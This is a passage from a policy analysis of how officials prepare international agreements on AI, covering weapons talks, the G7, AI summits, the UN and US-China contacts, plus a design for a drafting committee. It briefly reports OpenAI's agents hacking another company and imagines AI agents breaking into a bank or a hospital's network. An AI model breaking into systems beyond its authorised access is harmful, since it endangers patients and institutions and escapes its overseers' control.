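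Like-mindedness also seems to have affected whether concessions led to agreement. In Strasbourg, the United States and the EU both preferred a weak treaty to none, so each concession brought agreement closer. In Geneva, Russia apparently preferred no negotiation at all. The majority kept removing whatever Russia disliked, and very little was left.

A two-thirds vote would have let the majority in Geneva keep its text, but the result would not have bound Russia or the United States, because a protocol binds only states that consent to it. The likely reason for a government to block one anyway is that a treaty can still make a weapon look illegitimate, and allies and arms buyers may then pressure states that never joined.

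The officials in the weapons talks also had nobody above them who could settle a disagreement. When officials in Coreper, the EU's committee of ambassadors, cannot settle a point, ministers can decide it, usually by majority. The expert group on weapons reported to a review conference where the same governments had the same veto. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had set a 2026 deadline for launching negotiations towards a treaty, but could not make any government meet it.

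### Groundwork or delay

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the November result a "significant achievement", while accepting that others might see it less favourably. On this view, the officials' work has been slow but necessary. They have a shared definition, a task and a date. If governments become willing to act, perhaps after a disaster with an autonomous weapon, negotiators will not have to start from nothing. Governments finished the HFC amendment to the Montreal Protocol quickly after years of stalled talks, which supports this view.

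Critics think the talks mainly give the states developing the weapons more time. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Beatrice Fihn, founder of Lex International, said the decision to hold more talks pushed the problem back by two more years. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, complained that for the 14th year states had agreed only to keep talking. Activists say that armed drones able to strike targets independently have already appeared in some conflicts.

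Stalling is usually hard to identify from outside, but Russia's behaviour in November provides a little evidence of it. Russia could have vetoed the result of any talks held by consensus, so they would not have forced it to accept anything. If it had wanted a better treaty, it would have had little reason to refuse them. Stalling is therefore the more likely explanation, though Russia might have feared that agreeing to negotiate would concede that existing law is inadequate.

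The American position is less clear. Løvold blames both the United States and Russia for weakening the text, but ABC News reports that advocacy groups mainly blamed Russia for the obstruction.

Both readings can be partly right, because the experts may do useful work while some of their governments stall. Governments that give up on the CCW could also take the definition elsewhere, as they did with landmines in the 1990s. After a CCW review conference agreed to only limited restrictions, a group of states negotiated a full ban outside the CCW and signed it in 1997, though the United States, Russia and China never joined.

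### What carries over to frontier AI

These texts largely do not cover frontier AI. Private companies develop most of the leading models, and a party to the Council of Europe treaty can choose how far to apply the treaty's obligations to companies. Governments also want such models for intelligence and defence, which the treaty leaves out. The treaty would cover a ministry that uses a frontier model to decide on benefits, but it does not limit how a developer trains the model. A weapons protocol would apply to a drone that picks its own targets, whether or not the drone contained a frontier model.

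Weakening obligations so that more countries join would also work less well for a limit on AI training. Norway can protect people from harmful uses of AI even if the United States exempts its own companies, so an optional clause on uses still does some good. But if one country with a leading developer could choose not to apply a training limit, the others would fear falling behind and might refuse to apply it themselves.

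The order of the steps seems easier to copy. CAHAI could study the options without a mandate to negotiate, and the weapons experts could work on a definition, but neither group could decide by itself to open treaty negotiations. The Council of Europe's ministers made that decision before drafting began, while the diplomats in Geneva needed one another's agreement and each of them had a veto.

A committee on frontier AI would also depend on what its members had the domestic authority to promise. The EU could not negotiate seriously until its own law was far enough along, and American officials could not promise rules that Congress had not passed. Officials from governments without domestic rules for frontier developers would have similarly little to offer. While they waited for those rules, they could compare definitions and draft options, but they would have to leave the main obligations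 in brackets.

If one state blocked the talks, the others could try to leave the forum, as the landmine states did. Javadi prefers a binding UN treaty on AI with fewer members to a weak one that everyone signs, hoping that others will join later. That may be reasonable for human rights rules, since each new member protects more people. But an agreement to limit frontier training without the United States or China would not cover many of the developers it was meant to restrain.

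## Official-level preparation for frontier AI from 2023 to December 2026

Officials have also prepared texts on frontier AI in the G7, for the AI summits, between Washington and Beijing, and at the United Nations. None of the finished texts limits what a company may train. The G7 wrote a code of conduct for AI developers in about five months in 2023, but in October 2026 its digital ministers could not agree on a joint statement about frontier AI safety.

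### The Hiroshima process

In May 2023 the G7 leaders met in Hiroshima and told their ministers to set up a working group on generative AI, which produces text and images, by the end of the year. Officials from the seven states and the EU did the drafting under Japan's chairmanship, and the OECD supplied background research. Digital ministers reviewed the work by video in September. On 30 October the leaders issued eleven guiding principles and a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI.

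The officials had a mandate from the leaders and a deadline. The code was voluntary and addressed to companies, so no government had to change its laws. The United States also wanted a code of this kind, since the White House had obtained similar promises from leading American developers that July.

This project survived changes in the G7 presidency, which can easily cause G7 projects to lapse. In their Paris declaration of 29 May 2026, the G7's digital ministers credited Italy's and Canada's presidencies with advancing a framework for developers to report how they follow the code (G7, 2026). The OECD publishes the reports, so the process has some support from permanent staff, which the G7 lacks.

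Nineteen organisations reported in the first round in April 2025 and 31 in the second in October 2026, according to the Japanese news article *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026). A group of supporting governments had 70 members by August 2026, including the EU. But the developers report on themselves, so governments learn through this process only what each company chooses to disclose.

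### France's proposal for a high-level group

France, which held the G7 presidency in 2026, wanted governments to test models and exchange information themselves. As a modest start, ministers promised discussions in the May declaration on making different methods of assessing AI risk easier to compare. The OECD and members of an international network of government AI institutes would take part.

Official copies of G7 declarations contain brackets that are probably left over from earlier drafts. The May declaration has two stray closing brackets in its passage on energy, and a line-numbered copy of the G7 (2025) ministers' declaration from Montréal still has "the Republic of Korea", an invited guest, in square brackets. These brackets suggest that officials negotiate even voluntary texts phrase by phrase.

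By the leaders' summit in Evian on 15–17 June, governments were arguing about who could use frontier AI models. The week before, the US government had told Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its most advanced models. The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* describes talks about a "trusted partners" scheme that would restore access for selected countries or companies. Officials would need such access for any joint testing.

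The leaders also had lunch with the heads of several AI companies. KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI and democracies to cooperate* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for an international forum to set standards for testing. Emmanuel Macron wanted the G7 countries' "relevant agencies" to cooperate first on security. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, said that people had discussed several proposals and that the consensus was "we need something", which officials would have found hard to turn into a draft.

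Over the summer, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, and governments became more worried. On 22 September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, spoke to G7 counterparts about a "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before their release. According to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*, Prime Minister Mark Carney had suggested the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, as a template. Three days later, Solomon said governments needed something like a "red phone" for AI, according to Global News' *G7, G20 working on ‘pragmatic’ approach to AI regulation, minister says*.

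Meanwhile, France's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, was asking the G7 states to commit to a high-level group that would test the most advanced models and share information about risks and incidents. She later described two ministerial meetings on the proposal, in September and October. Jiji Press counts the October meeting as the first since May, so the September one was probably an informal call, perhaps the one Solomon described.

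### The chair's statement of 20 October

The seven governments, the EU and the OECD discussed frontier AI at the October meeting, which took place online. Five guest countries joined only for the other topic, protecting minors online. Afterwards France published a chair's statement, which a presidency issues in its own name without needing the other governments' approval.

The fullest account of its contents, by 春夏冬, relies on the Japanese government's provisional translation. Ministers discussed how developers could reduce risks at every stage, including before release. They wanted the G7 states to coordinate on identifying risks and sharing information about incidents. They also "were able to consider" several ways to strengthen this coordination, including a dedicated high-level group.

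The group would help the G7's existing channels work together, especially in a serious, fast-moving incident. A footnote lists four of them: a digital and technology working group, a working group of national cybersecurity agencies, a group of cyber experts from finance ministries and other financial authorities, and the Ise-Shima Cyber Group, which belongs to the foreign ministers' track. An AI agent breaking into a bank could concern all four.

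Jiji Press reported that the G7 had agreed to strengthen cooperation and to consider common methods of assessing risk. This is compatible with the statement, though it sounds firmer, because agreeing to consider common methods does not commit a government to using them.

On 4 November, Le Hénanff told the French Senate that the effort had failed. The United States would not make a joint statement with the other six and had asked them to wait for the results of its own assessment, according to topontiki.gr's *Μπλόκο των ΗΠΑ στη γαλλική πρωτοβουλία για την ασφάλεια της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης* (2026). UA.News' *US did not support France's initiative on advanced AI safety* reports that a White House official called the French idea a vaguely defined framework and worried that it would create unnecessary bureaucracy. The official pointed instead to President Donald Trump's Super Intelligence Force,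 which brings the US government and industry together.

The complaint about vagueness has some basis. Le Hénanff spoke of a group that would test models, while the chair's statement described one that would connect four existing groups. Testing requires engineers, computing power and access to models, whereas coordination mainly requires senior officials whom the other groups can reach quickly. Drafting agreements was not the group's main job in either version, so France might not have created a pre-negotiation committee even if it had succeeded.

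Officials can fix a vague mandate in a few meetings, but they can do much less about a government that does not want to sign anything until it has finished its own review. That review may be a real reason to wait or a way of stalling.

France planned to return to the talks in December, and by 5 December it had not announced an agreement on the high-level group. It hosted a G7 competition summit on AI inputs early that month (Autorité de la concurrence, 2026), but competition authorities deal with issues such as access to computing power and data rather than testing or incidents. The United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027, so the government that rejected the high-level group will then set the agenda and write the first drafts.

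Le Hénanff wants to continue with European partners in the meantime, using France's AI evaluation institute, INESIA, and its public research institute for digital technology, Inria. France and its partners could develop common tests without American approval but would still need access to American models.

### What the G7 finance officials did differently

The United States did accept preparatory work on frontier AI in another part of the G7. In Evian the leaders said they would ask finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability, productivity and labour markets. In October the finance ministers and central bank governors met in Bangkok and approved exercises that simulate AI-driven attacks on the financial system.

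The deputies of the G7 finance leaders had been discussing simulated AI cyberattacks before the leaders agreed to hold them, Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said in The News' *G7 finance leaders agree to simulate AI cyberattacks after IMF warning*. Officials will write the attack scenarios, and some exercises may include private banks. The authorities plan to use the results to update their response manuals.

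This is close to how Coreper, the EU's committee of ambassadors, works, although the subject was much smaller. Officials prepared a specific proposal and ministers approved it. In the digital track, France appears to have sought the ministers' commitment first and left much of the detail for later.

The finance officials also had an established channel through the G7's financial cyber experts, who had issued a statement on AI a year earlier. The statement, which HM Treasury (2025) published on 6 October 2025, encouraged governments to monitor the technology and deal with new cyber risks.

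But the order of the steps may not explain the difference. A simulated attack on a bank does not require any government to share its models or accept an outside judgement of them. The United States might have rejected a joint testing group no matter how well officials had prepared it.

Its refusal in October was more likely about frontier AI safety itself, or France's plan for it, than about joint texts in general. The G7 foreign ministers issued a joint text after meeting in Paris on 9–10 November, the Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *Joint declaration following the G7 Foreign Ministers' Meeting in Paris* (2026).

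### AI summits and their changing hosts

The AI summits have no permanent drafting group. Each host appoints its own team, chooses the themes and circulates the drafts, and the next host largely starts again. For the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, the British prime minister appointed Matt Clifford, a technology investor, and Jonathan Black, a former British sherpa, to lead the preparations. The summit was about safety, and both the United States and China supported its declaration.

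Later hosts widened the summit agenda. South Korea added innovation and inclusion in 2024, France gave more attention to jobs and the public interest in 2025, and India concentrated on development and access in 2026. The wider agenda brought in more governments, but it also meant officials could not improve the same text on frontier AI over several summits.

The preparations failed most visibly in Paris in February 2025. About 60 countries, including China, India and Germany, agreed on a declaration, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. Both had signed similar declarations at earlier summits. An official present at the talks on the text said the Americans disliked its wording on a multilateral approach, according to Euro2day's *ΗΠΑ και Βρετανία δεν υπέγραψαν τη διακήρυξη για την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη*. The British government wanted more practical clarity on global governance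 and thought the text did too little to address the harder questions of national security.

These objections would have been hard to satisfy together, since more detail on global governance could have made the text even less attractive to the United States. Trump had also taken office only three weeks before the summit, so much of the earlier work had involved Biden administration officials. A permanent committee would have faced the same change of administration, although its members might have noticed the new American position a little sooner.

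India's summit in February 2026 produced a voluntary declaration that both the United States and China endorsed. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in 2027 and will have to decide how much of India's agenda to keep.

The work between summits is mostly technical. In 2024, government AI institutes formed an international network, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, through which they compare ways to test models. Researchers also update an international report on AI safety. Both groups produce material useful to negotiators, but neither has a mandate to draft an agreement between governments.

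### The Paris Call of 9 November 2026

Three weeks after the G7 ministers' meeting, Macron gathered governments and companies online and issued the Paris Call for AI safety and security. Six governments signed the declaration: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) also lists as signatories four civil society and research organisations and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Others can still sign it.

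The United States, the United Kingdom and Japan are not on that list. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, took part in the meeting, and Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more technical exchanges on risk assessment. But she also stressed that states could monitor models in different ways, according to Libnanews (2026). This may help explain why Japan did not sign.

France seems to have reused some of its G7 text in the Paris Call. Its chair's statement in October had described frontier models as crossing borders in their development, deployment and impact, and their risks and opportunities as "inherently global". The Paris Call contains almost the same sentence. Although a chair's statement is not binding, it let France keep wording that it could offer to a smaller group a few weeks later.

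The signatories promised to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework should cover misuse, such as help with cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons, and loss of human control over a model. They also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a shared public repository.

Another promise is to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise. For an American developer, the effect of this promise therefore depends largely on what the US government, which did not sign, decides to require.

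The official copies of the declaration differ slightly. The Élysée's copy, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), includes verification among the areas where the signatories want immediate results. The Canadian copy omits that word from the same sentence. This could be a clerical mistake or a late change, but it matters because governments disagree a great deal about verification. In treaty negotiations, lawyers would normally catch such a difference before anyone signed.

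According to Libnanews, the French announcement included no timetable or penalties. The Call's signatories could still use its fairly specific list of tasks for officials as the agenda for a drafting group. Some of the leading developers would take part, but the governments of the two countries where most frontier models come from would not.

### The United States and China

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to exchange views on risks, but no second round followed before Biden left office. In November 2024 the two leaders agreed that humans, rather than AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. This statement was important but short, and it did not need a committee to keep it up to date.

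Contact resumed at the leaders' level when Trump and Xi met at a summit in May 2026. In September the two governments agreed on a dialogue about AI and a channel for incidents. This could be the most important of these contacts for frontier AI, since a limit on training would need both countries.

A channel for handling incidents serves a different purpose from a drafting committee. Solomon's "red phone" recalls the hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed in June 1963 to set up for emergency messages between their leaders, after the Cuban missile crisis. Separate teams of negotiators wrote that summer's treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

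An AI channel could still help future negotiators. To report an incident, officials first have to decide what counts as one, who should report it and how quickly. They would need the same definitions for a treaty. Regular use would also show each side whether the other reports honestly, at least about incidents it could discover by other means.

The dialogue would be closer to a preparatory committee if each government named officials to meet on a schedule and instructed them to produce a text. Less than three months after the September agreement, it is too early to treat the dialogue as regular contact of that kind. Caution is warranted because the 2024 talks had only one round, and because either government could suspend the dialogue over an unrelated dispute, such as Taiwan or export controls on chips.

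### The United Nations

The UN usually has one or two ambassadors draft a General Assembly resolution, and calls them co-facilitators when there are two. In September 2024, governments agreed in the Global Digital Compact to create a scientific panel on AI and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Assembly's president then asked the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain to work out the details.

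The two ambassadors issued a zero draft in March 2025, consulted the other governments in New York and revised the text several times. The Assembly adopted it without a vote on 26 August 2025. As co-facilitators, the ambassadors had considerable influence because they wrote each version, but they had to keep the new bodies fairly weak to satisfy nearly 200 governments. The panel's reports must be relevant to policy without recommending particular policies, and both bodies deal only with non-military uses of AI.

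The agreement lasted only until February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. A consensus that officials have prepared can therefore break down at the next step, especially when the first text postpones an important decision, such as who sits on the panel.

The Dialogue held its first session in Geneva in July 2026. Its two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, consulted governments and other groups about the programme beforehand and were responsible for writing a summary afterwards. Like the chair's statement from France, a co-chairs' summary does not need every government's approval, so it is easier to finish but also to ignore.

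The 2027 session in New York has a more demanding task. Under the 2025 resolution, its co-chairs are to hold consultations in which governments agree on "common understandings" about the priorities for AI governance, which will then feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact. Governments would have to negotiate the text of these understandings, so the consultations will resemble the work of a pre-negotiation committee for a while. However, the resolution does not keep the same officials in place afterwards, and the text may be little more than a list of subjects.

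Some governments want to move faster. On 22 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly, 20 countries, including Canada, Germany, Norway and South Africa, jointly proposed that UN members explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models reach certain capabilities (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). The same day, Trump told the Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

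The 20 governments went further than the Dialogue, since an institution of this kind would need a founding agreement. To write a zero draft of one, officials would have to decide how to verify compliance, which capabilities should trigger a meeting, and what states could do once they met, all of which a joint statement can leave open.

### Britain's G20 presidency in 2027

The United Kingdom will hold the G20 presidency in 2027, and Burnham intends to make AI a leading topic of its discussions. Libnanews reports that the UK wants to advance international standards while promoting uses such as cancer and dementia research. Burnham has also offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models.

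The G20 includes the United States, China, India and the EU, so it covers far more of frontier AI development than the Paris Call's six governments do. Britain will chair its sherpa meetings and would normally write the first draft of the leaders' text. Ministers have also begun to talk. Solomon convened a meeting on AI safety with G20 counterparts in September 2026, according to Narcity.

However, the G20 works by consensus, so the American position that stopped a joint statement among seven governments could also stop one there. Britain may find more support for testing methods or incident reports than for a new institution. It also has only a year before another government chooses the priorities.

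### How close these channels are to a standing committee

The next table summarises the preparation in each channel.

| Channel | Who prepares | Between which meetings | Power to draft | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima process | G7 officials, with OECD support | Leaders' meetings in 2023, then yearly ministers' meetings | Principles, a code and a reporting framework, all voluntary | 31 organisations have reported in the second round |
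| G7 digital ministers | National officials, under the presidency | Ministers' meetings in May and October 2026 | Joint declarations, if all agree | A joint declaration in May, only a chair's statement in October |
| G7 finance ministers | Finance deputies and cyber experts | Ministers' meetings | Specific proposals for ministers | Approved exercises on AI cyberattacks |
| AI summits | The host's team, with other governments' officials | Roughly yearly summits | Voluntary declarations | Four summits, with no permanent drafting group |
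| Paris Call | France, with the other signatories | One online meeting | A voluntary declaration | Six governments signed, with no timetable |
| United States and China | Officials of the two governments | Leaders' meetings | No known mandate for a treaty text | Agreement on a dialogue and an incident channel |
| UN Global Dialogue | Two co-chairs, usually ambassadors | Yearly sessions | A summary in 2026, "common understandings" in 2027 | First session held in July 2026 |
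| G20 | Sherpas, with Britain in the chair in 2027 | Yearly summits | The leaders' declaration, by consensus | British plans to give AI priority |

None of these channels is yet a standing pre-negotiation committee for binding agreements on frontier AI. The G7's digital working group is the closest equivalent for voluntary texts. Its members are national officials, it continues from one presidency to the next, and it prepares the texts that ministers adopt. But frontier AI is only part of its work, China is not a member, and its agenda in 2027 will depend on the United States.

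The US-China dialogue includes the two most important participants, but it is not yet clear whether it will meet regularly. The UN's consultations in 2027 will include both countries and should produce an agreed text, but the UN plans to hold them only once. The G20 sherpas meet regularly and include representatives of both countries, although they have to cover every subject on the leaders' agenda.

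To turn one of these channels into a standing committee, governments would have to give the same officials a continuing mandate to draft texts on frontier AI. The United States declined to do this even for a group on testing and incidents. The finance officials' exercises suggest that the United States may accept narrower work, and Britain can test that in the G20 next year.

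## How a standing committee for frontier AI could be designed

Nobody appears to have published a full design for a committee that would prepare agreements on frontier AI, along the lines of Coreper, the EU's committee of ambassadors. Most published designs describe what governments might create at the end of a negotiation. For example, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* discusses an agency, a treaty and an allied partnership. The proposals listed in *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) include a framework convention and a scheme for developers to pause together. Officials would still need a forum for drafting the founding texts.

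The closest design is in *Coordinating Committee for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Jelinek, Kerimi and Wallach, 2022), which proposes a permanent G20 committee with its own charter that could help prepare and negotiate treaties. But its members would be heads of government and "key non-state representatives", who could not spend weeks resolving disputed wording in a draft. Jelinek and colleagues worried that G20 states might refuse such a large commitment, so they suggested starting with a voluntary forum.

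UN negotiators briefly considered a standing body of governments in 2025. According to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, one draft included a "Plenary on AI" that would have met twice a year under the General Assembly, mainly to discuss the work of the new scientific panel. The resolution the Assembly adopted that August created only the panel and the yearly Global Dialogue.

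### Proposals that supply parts of a design

Wilkinson and colleagues set three conditions for treaty texts meant to be ready for a crisis. States should settle the core early, including the main obligations, the wording and, in general terms, how to handle violations. The text should consist of modules that governments can adapt to the crisis and amend later. Governments should be able to apply it through existing enforcement bodies.

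Wilkinson and colleagues suggest that governments draft agreements in calm conditions and leave the difficult questions of enforcement, cost-sharing and sovereignty for later. This would make drafting faster, but governments would then have to negotiate the hardest parts during an emergency.

The preference for existing institutions is based on three case studies. After the 2008 financial crisis, governments could work through established bodies. The WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 led to reforms in Britain but few international rules, because no international institution had jurisdiction or a procedure ready. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization was too weak to coordinate national responses. Three cases can't prove that institutions caused the different outcomes, especially since governments also disagreed about how the pandemic began, but they suggest that a committee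 set up after an AI disaster might start too late.

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025) proposes to address the lack of continuity between AI summits with a small permanent secretariat, cooperation between the previous, current and next hosts, and technical and ministerial meetings between summits. A committee of leading AI countries would maintain a multi-year agenda. These arrangements would supply much of what a preparatory committee needs, but each host would keep the final say over what its summit produces. Governments would have to let the agenda committee draft text as well for it to become a pre-negotiation committee.

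*Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) proposes a 24-month process for the UN, leading to a "roadmap" with six annexes, one of them on evaluating frontier models. Governments would spend six months identifying priorities, a year discussing them with experts, and the last six months working on a zero draft. This order could avoid the trouble in the plastics talks, where delegates added wording before agreeing on the treaty's purpose. However, the annexes might contain no binding obligations, and the UN created the Dialogue as a forum for discussion.

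The Asia Society examines which officials would need to attend talks between the United States and China. Each government needs people who can test models, judge security risks, understand the effects on industry, conduct diplomacy and get decisions from top leaders. In Washington, these jobs belong to different agencies. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has the most expertise in testing but no power to regulate, while the Treasury secretary has the president's confidence but only a small staff. China's foreign ministry can negotiate but cannot direct the ministries responsible for industry, planning and security.

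The 2024 US-China talks ended when a new American administration took office. The Asia Society mainly blames their reliance on generalist diplomats and security staff, though the talks might have ended even with different staff. Staffing still matters, because a delegation made up only of diplomats could agree to a commitment without knowing whether anyone at home could carry it out.

### Allies, middle powers or all the major AI states

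*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) compares three groups that could work on standards: the countries that signed the Seoul summit declaration, those countries plus China, and all countries. A drafting committee could have a similar range of members, and middle powers could also form their own committee.

Allies already share intelligence, and Wilkinson and colleagues think allied institutes are the most feasible starting point for joint crisis teams. The United States could also reward allies that cooperate by giving them access to its models, as under the "trusted partners" scheme that G7 leaders discussed in Evian. But a government that depends on the United States for access might hesitate to oppose it in the committee. An alliance doesn't guarantee agreement either, as France found when it proposed a G7 group on testing and incidents.

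A committee of middle powers could start without American approval, but its members would have little to bargain with. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75% and China's at 15%, which leaves about 10% for everyone else. The paper proposes that mid-sized economies build frontier models jointly. This would strengthen their bargaining position, but it would take years and a great deal of money.

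Washington might also object. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes a draft State Department letter to countries that had signed an American statement on AI. The draft, which Reuters reported in August, warned that belonging to Pax Silica, a US-led supply-chain initiative, was incompatible with joining "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with American ones. The likely target was a rival Chinese organisation, but the wording was broad enough to worry other groups too. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

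Including all the major AI states would give a committee the widest coverage. To make this possible, *A Proposed Scheme for International Diplomacy on AI Governance* (Bayer, 2025) would leave human rights and other contested values out of the agreement and concentrate on preventing a global catastrophe. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026) would base obligations on what a model can do, regardless of who built it, so that American and Chinese models face the same rules. Stauffacher also thinks most countries will reject binding limits unless they get access to the technology in return.

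That demand has already slowed UN talks. In June 2025, a large group of developing countries negotiating alongside China refused to support the draft on the scientific panel and the Dialogue. They wanted the new arrangements to prioritize helping developing countries with their own AI policies (Global Partners Digital, 2025).

Velasco and colleagues suggest a compromise with two tracks. A core group would deal with advanced AI, and governments would choose its members by criteria such as AI capability and legal authority over leading developers. More countries would join a separate track on public benefits.

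The committee's best membership probably depends on the agreement being prepared. Five countries could usefully warn one another about AI incidents even if no others joined, but a limit on AI training would need to include the United States and China.

### Where officials would work and how they would decide

Resident officials would be in continuous contact with each other, but frontier AI alone might give them too little work and too few favours to trade. Governments could reduce both problems by appointing diplomats who also handle cybersecurity, export controls and technical standards. Geneva would be a practical location, since many governments already have missions there.

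Travelling officials cost less and stay close to the ministries and laboratories whose advice they need. A mixed system may work best, with diplomats in one city and specialists who travel there for particular texts. The EU's subgroup on simplification, which prepared the 2026 changes to the AI Act, similarly pairs a permanent delegate with a specialist.

The committee would benefit from separate voting rules for sending a draft to ministers and for accepting its obligations. The United States and China would almost certainly refuse to let other countries outvote them on obligations. They would risk less by allowing a vote on sending a draft forward, because a treaty binds only states that consent to it.

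The committee could aim for consensus but, after a fixed number of readings, let two-thirds of its members send the text to ministers along with the minority's wording. The Council of Europe's AI committee had a similar rule. The two-thirds rule would stop one delegation from keeping a text from ministers forever, though it might lead a government that doesn't want the treaty to refuse to join the committee.

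### Testing institutes, companies and secrecy

A committee would need technical advice it could trust. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend getting it from government AI safety and security institutes, because some already test models together and have agreements with developers. An institute could tell negotiators, for example, how many existing models a proposed threshold would cover. Institutes would do better to answer such questions in writing and leave the bargaining to diplomats. If the same people did both, other delegations might suspect them of shaping the findings to suit their government.

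The institutes also have political problems. The Asia Society reports that the White House removed CAISI's new head after four days in April 2026, and that officials reportedly told the centre in June to stop publishing evaluations while the government implemented a new executive order. The most obvious Chinese counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is a network that does not test models itself, although some of its members do, so China would need to choose particular laboratories to work with CAISI.

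Proposals differ most on the role of companies. Velasco and colleagues would include leading AI developers in the core group, or make them observers if only countries could be members. Bayer would make companies full members but give governments a veto over basic standards. One reason to include companies is that they can sometimes agree on technical standards even when their governments are hostile to each other.

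The argument against giving companies seats is that they would help write rules that cost them money. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* raises a related concern about American proposals for an industry-funded regulator. It compares companies paying their own evaluators to banks paying the agencies that rated their products before the 2008 crisis. Even public representatives on such a regulator's board can drift from public priorities.

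The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) proposes a panel of experts with no direct ties to governments or industry, advised by a separate council of large and small companies. A drafting committee could likewise ask companies to comment on each draft without letting them into the negotiations. In June 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI told G7 leaders not to cede their responsibilities to AI labs (Japan Today, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*), so OpenAI, at least, would have little reason to object to having no vote.

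Officials also need some privacy, but drafts are hard to keep secret. An EU working party discussed versions of the Paris AI summit statement on 14, 21 and 31 January 2025, according to the Council of the EU. Several sources gave a draft dated 30 January to the news site Transformer, which published it in *Leaked* the week before the summit, along with experts' criticism.

A committee could publish its mandate, the zero draft and each later version of the text, but keep confidential the positions that governments take in the room. A leaked draft would then do little damage, and delegates could still explore a concession without announcing it.

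### A hypothetical clause on serious AI incidents

In this invented example, ten governments, including the United States and China, have a drafting committee in Geneva. In January, their ministers give it until the end of June to write a clause requiring governments to notify one another of serious incidents involving frontier AI. The committee's mandate excludes military systems and limits on training.

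The chair's zero draft covers "any event in which a frontier AI model causes serious harm". The testing institutes try this definition on three cases:

- **A hacked hospital:** an AI agent breaks into a foreign hospital's network and disrupts surgery. The definition covers this.
- **A near miss:** a developer stops a user who has almost obtained working instructions for making a dangerous pathogen. The definition misses this because nobody was harmed.
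- **An outage:** a chatbot stops working for six hours and some businesses lose money. The definition might cover this, although no government wants to hear about it.

The officials then write a more precise text, still with brackets:

> A serious incident is an event in which the malfunction or misuse of a frontier AI model, or a loss of human control over it, causes [or could readily have caused] death, serious injury, or damage above [$10 million] [$100 million] [$1 billion] in another party's territory. Each party shall notify the other parties of a serious incident within [24] [72] hours after [the developer] [its national authority] becomes aware of it.

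Officials could put the definition of a frontier model in an annex, which ministers could update without renegotiating the clause that uses it. They could borrow Stauffacher's suggested definition, which combines a training threshold of 10^26 to 10^27 computing operations with demonstrated capabilities. Stauffacher recommends regular reviews because better algorithms make computing power a less reliable measure of capability.

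To set the damage threshold, the institutes examine 200 past incidents. Sixty caused more than $10 million in damage, nine caused more than $100 million, and none reached $1 billion. The officials reject a $1 billion threshold because none of these incidents would have triggered a notification based on damage alone. Several governments say they could not investigate as many incidents as a $10 million threshold would require, so the committee agrees on $100 million.

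When the clock starts matters more than whether the deadline for notifying other governments is 24 or 72 hours. Suppose one country's law gives developers 15 days to report an incident to the national authority. If the clock starts when the authority finds out, other governments may learn of the incident 18 days after the developer did under a 72-hour deadline. Cutting the deadline to 24 hours would save only two days. Starting the clock when the developer finds out would save 15, but the country would have to change its law.

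The officials agree on a short alert within 72 hours and a full report within 30 days. They leave the starting point in brackets.

Lawyers then check the text and ask whether "aware" means suspecting an incident or confirming it. The Chinese and French versions suggest different answers, so the committee changes the phrase to "has reasonable grounds to believe that an incident has occurred". The lawyers also add an exception that lets a government withhold technical details for security reasons, though it must still report the incident. They warn that three governments have no legal power to demand the necessary information from developers.

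By June, the committee has two choices left for ministers:

| Question | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Which incidents count? | Only those that caused harm | Also near misses |
| When do the 72 hours start? | When the national authority has reasonable grounds | When the developer has reasonable grounds |

The officials could not settle these questions themselves. Reporting near misses would mean telling rival governments about weaknesses in a country's leading models, possibly before the developer had fixed them. Counting the reporting deadline from when the developer learns of an incident would require new laws in some countries. Ministers might compromise, for example by including near misses but counting the deadline from when the national authority learns of the incident. They could discuss that compromise in an afternoon, which would not have been possible with the original draft.

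### Whether the committee would be needless bureaucracy

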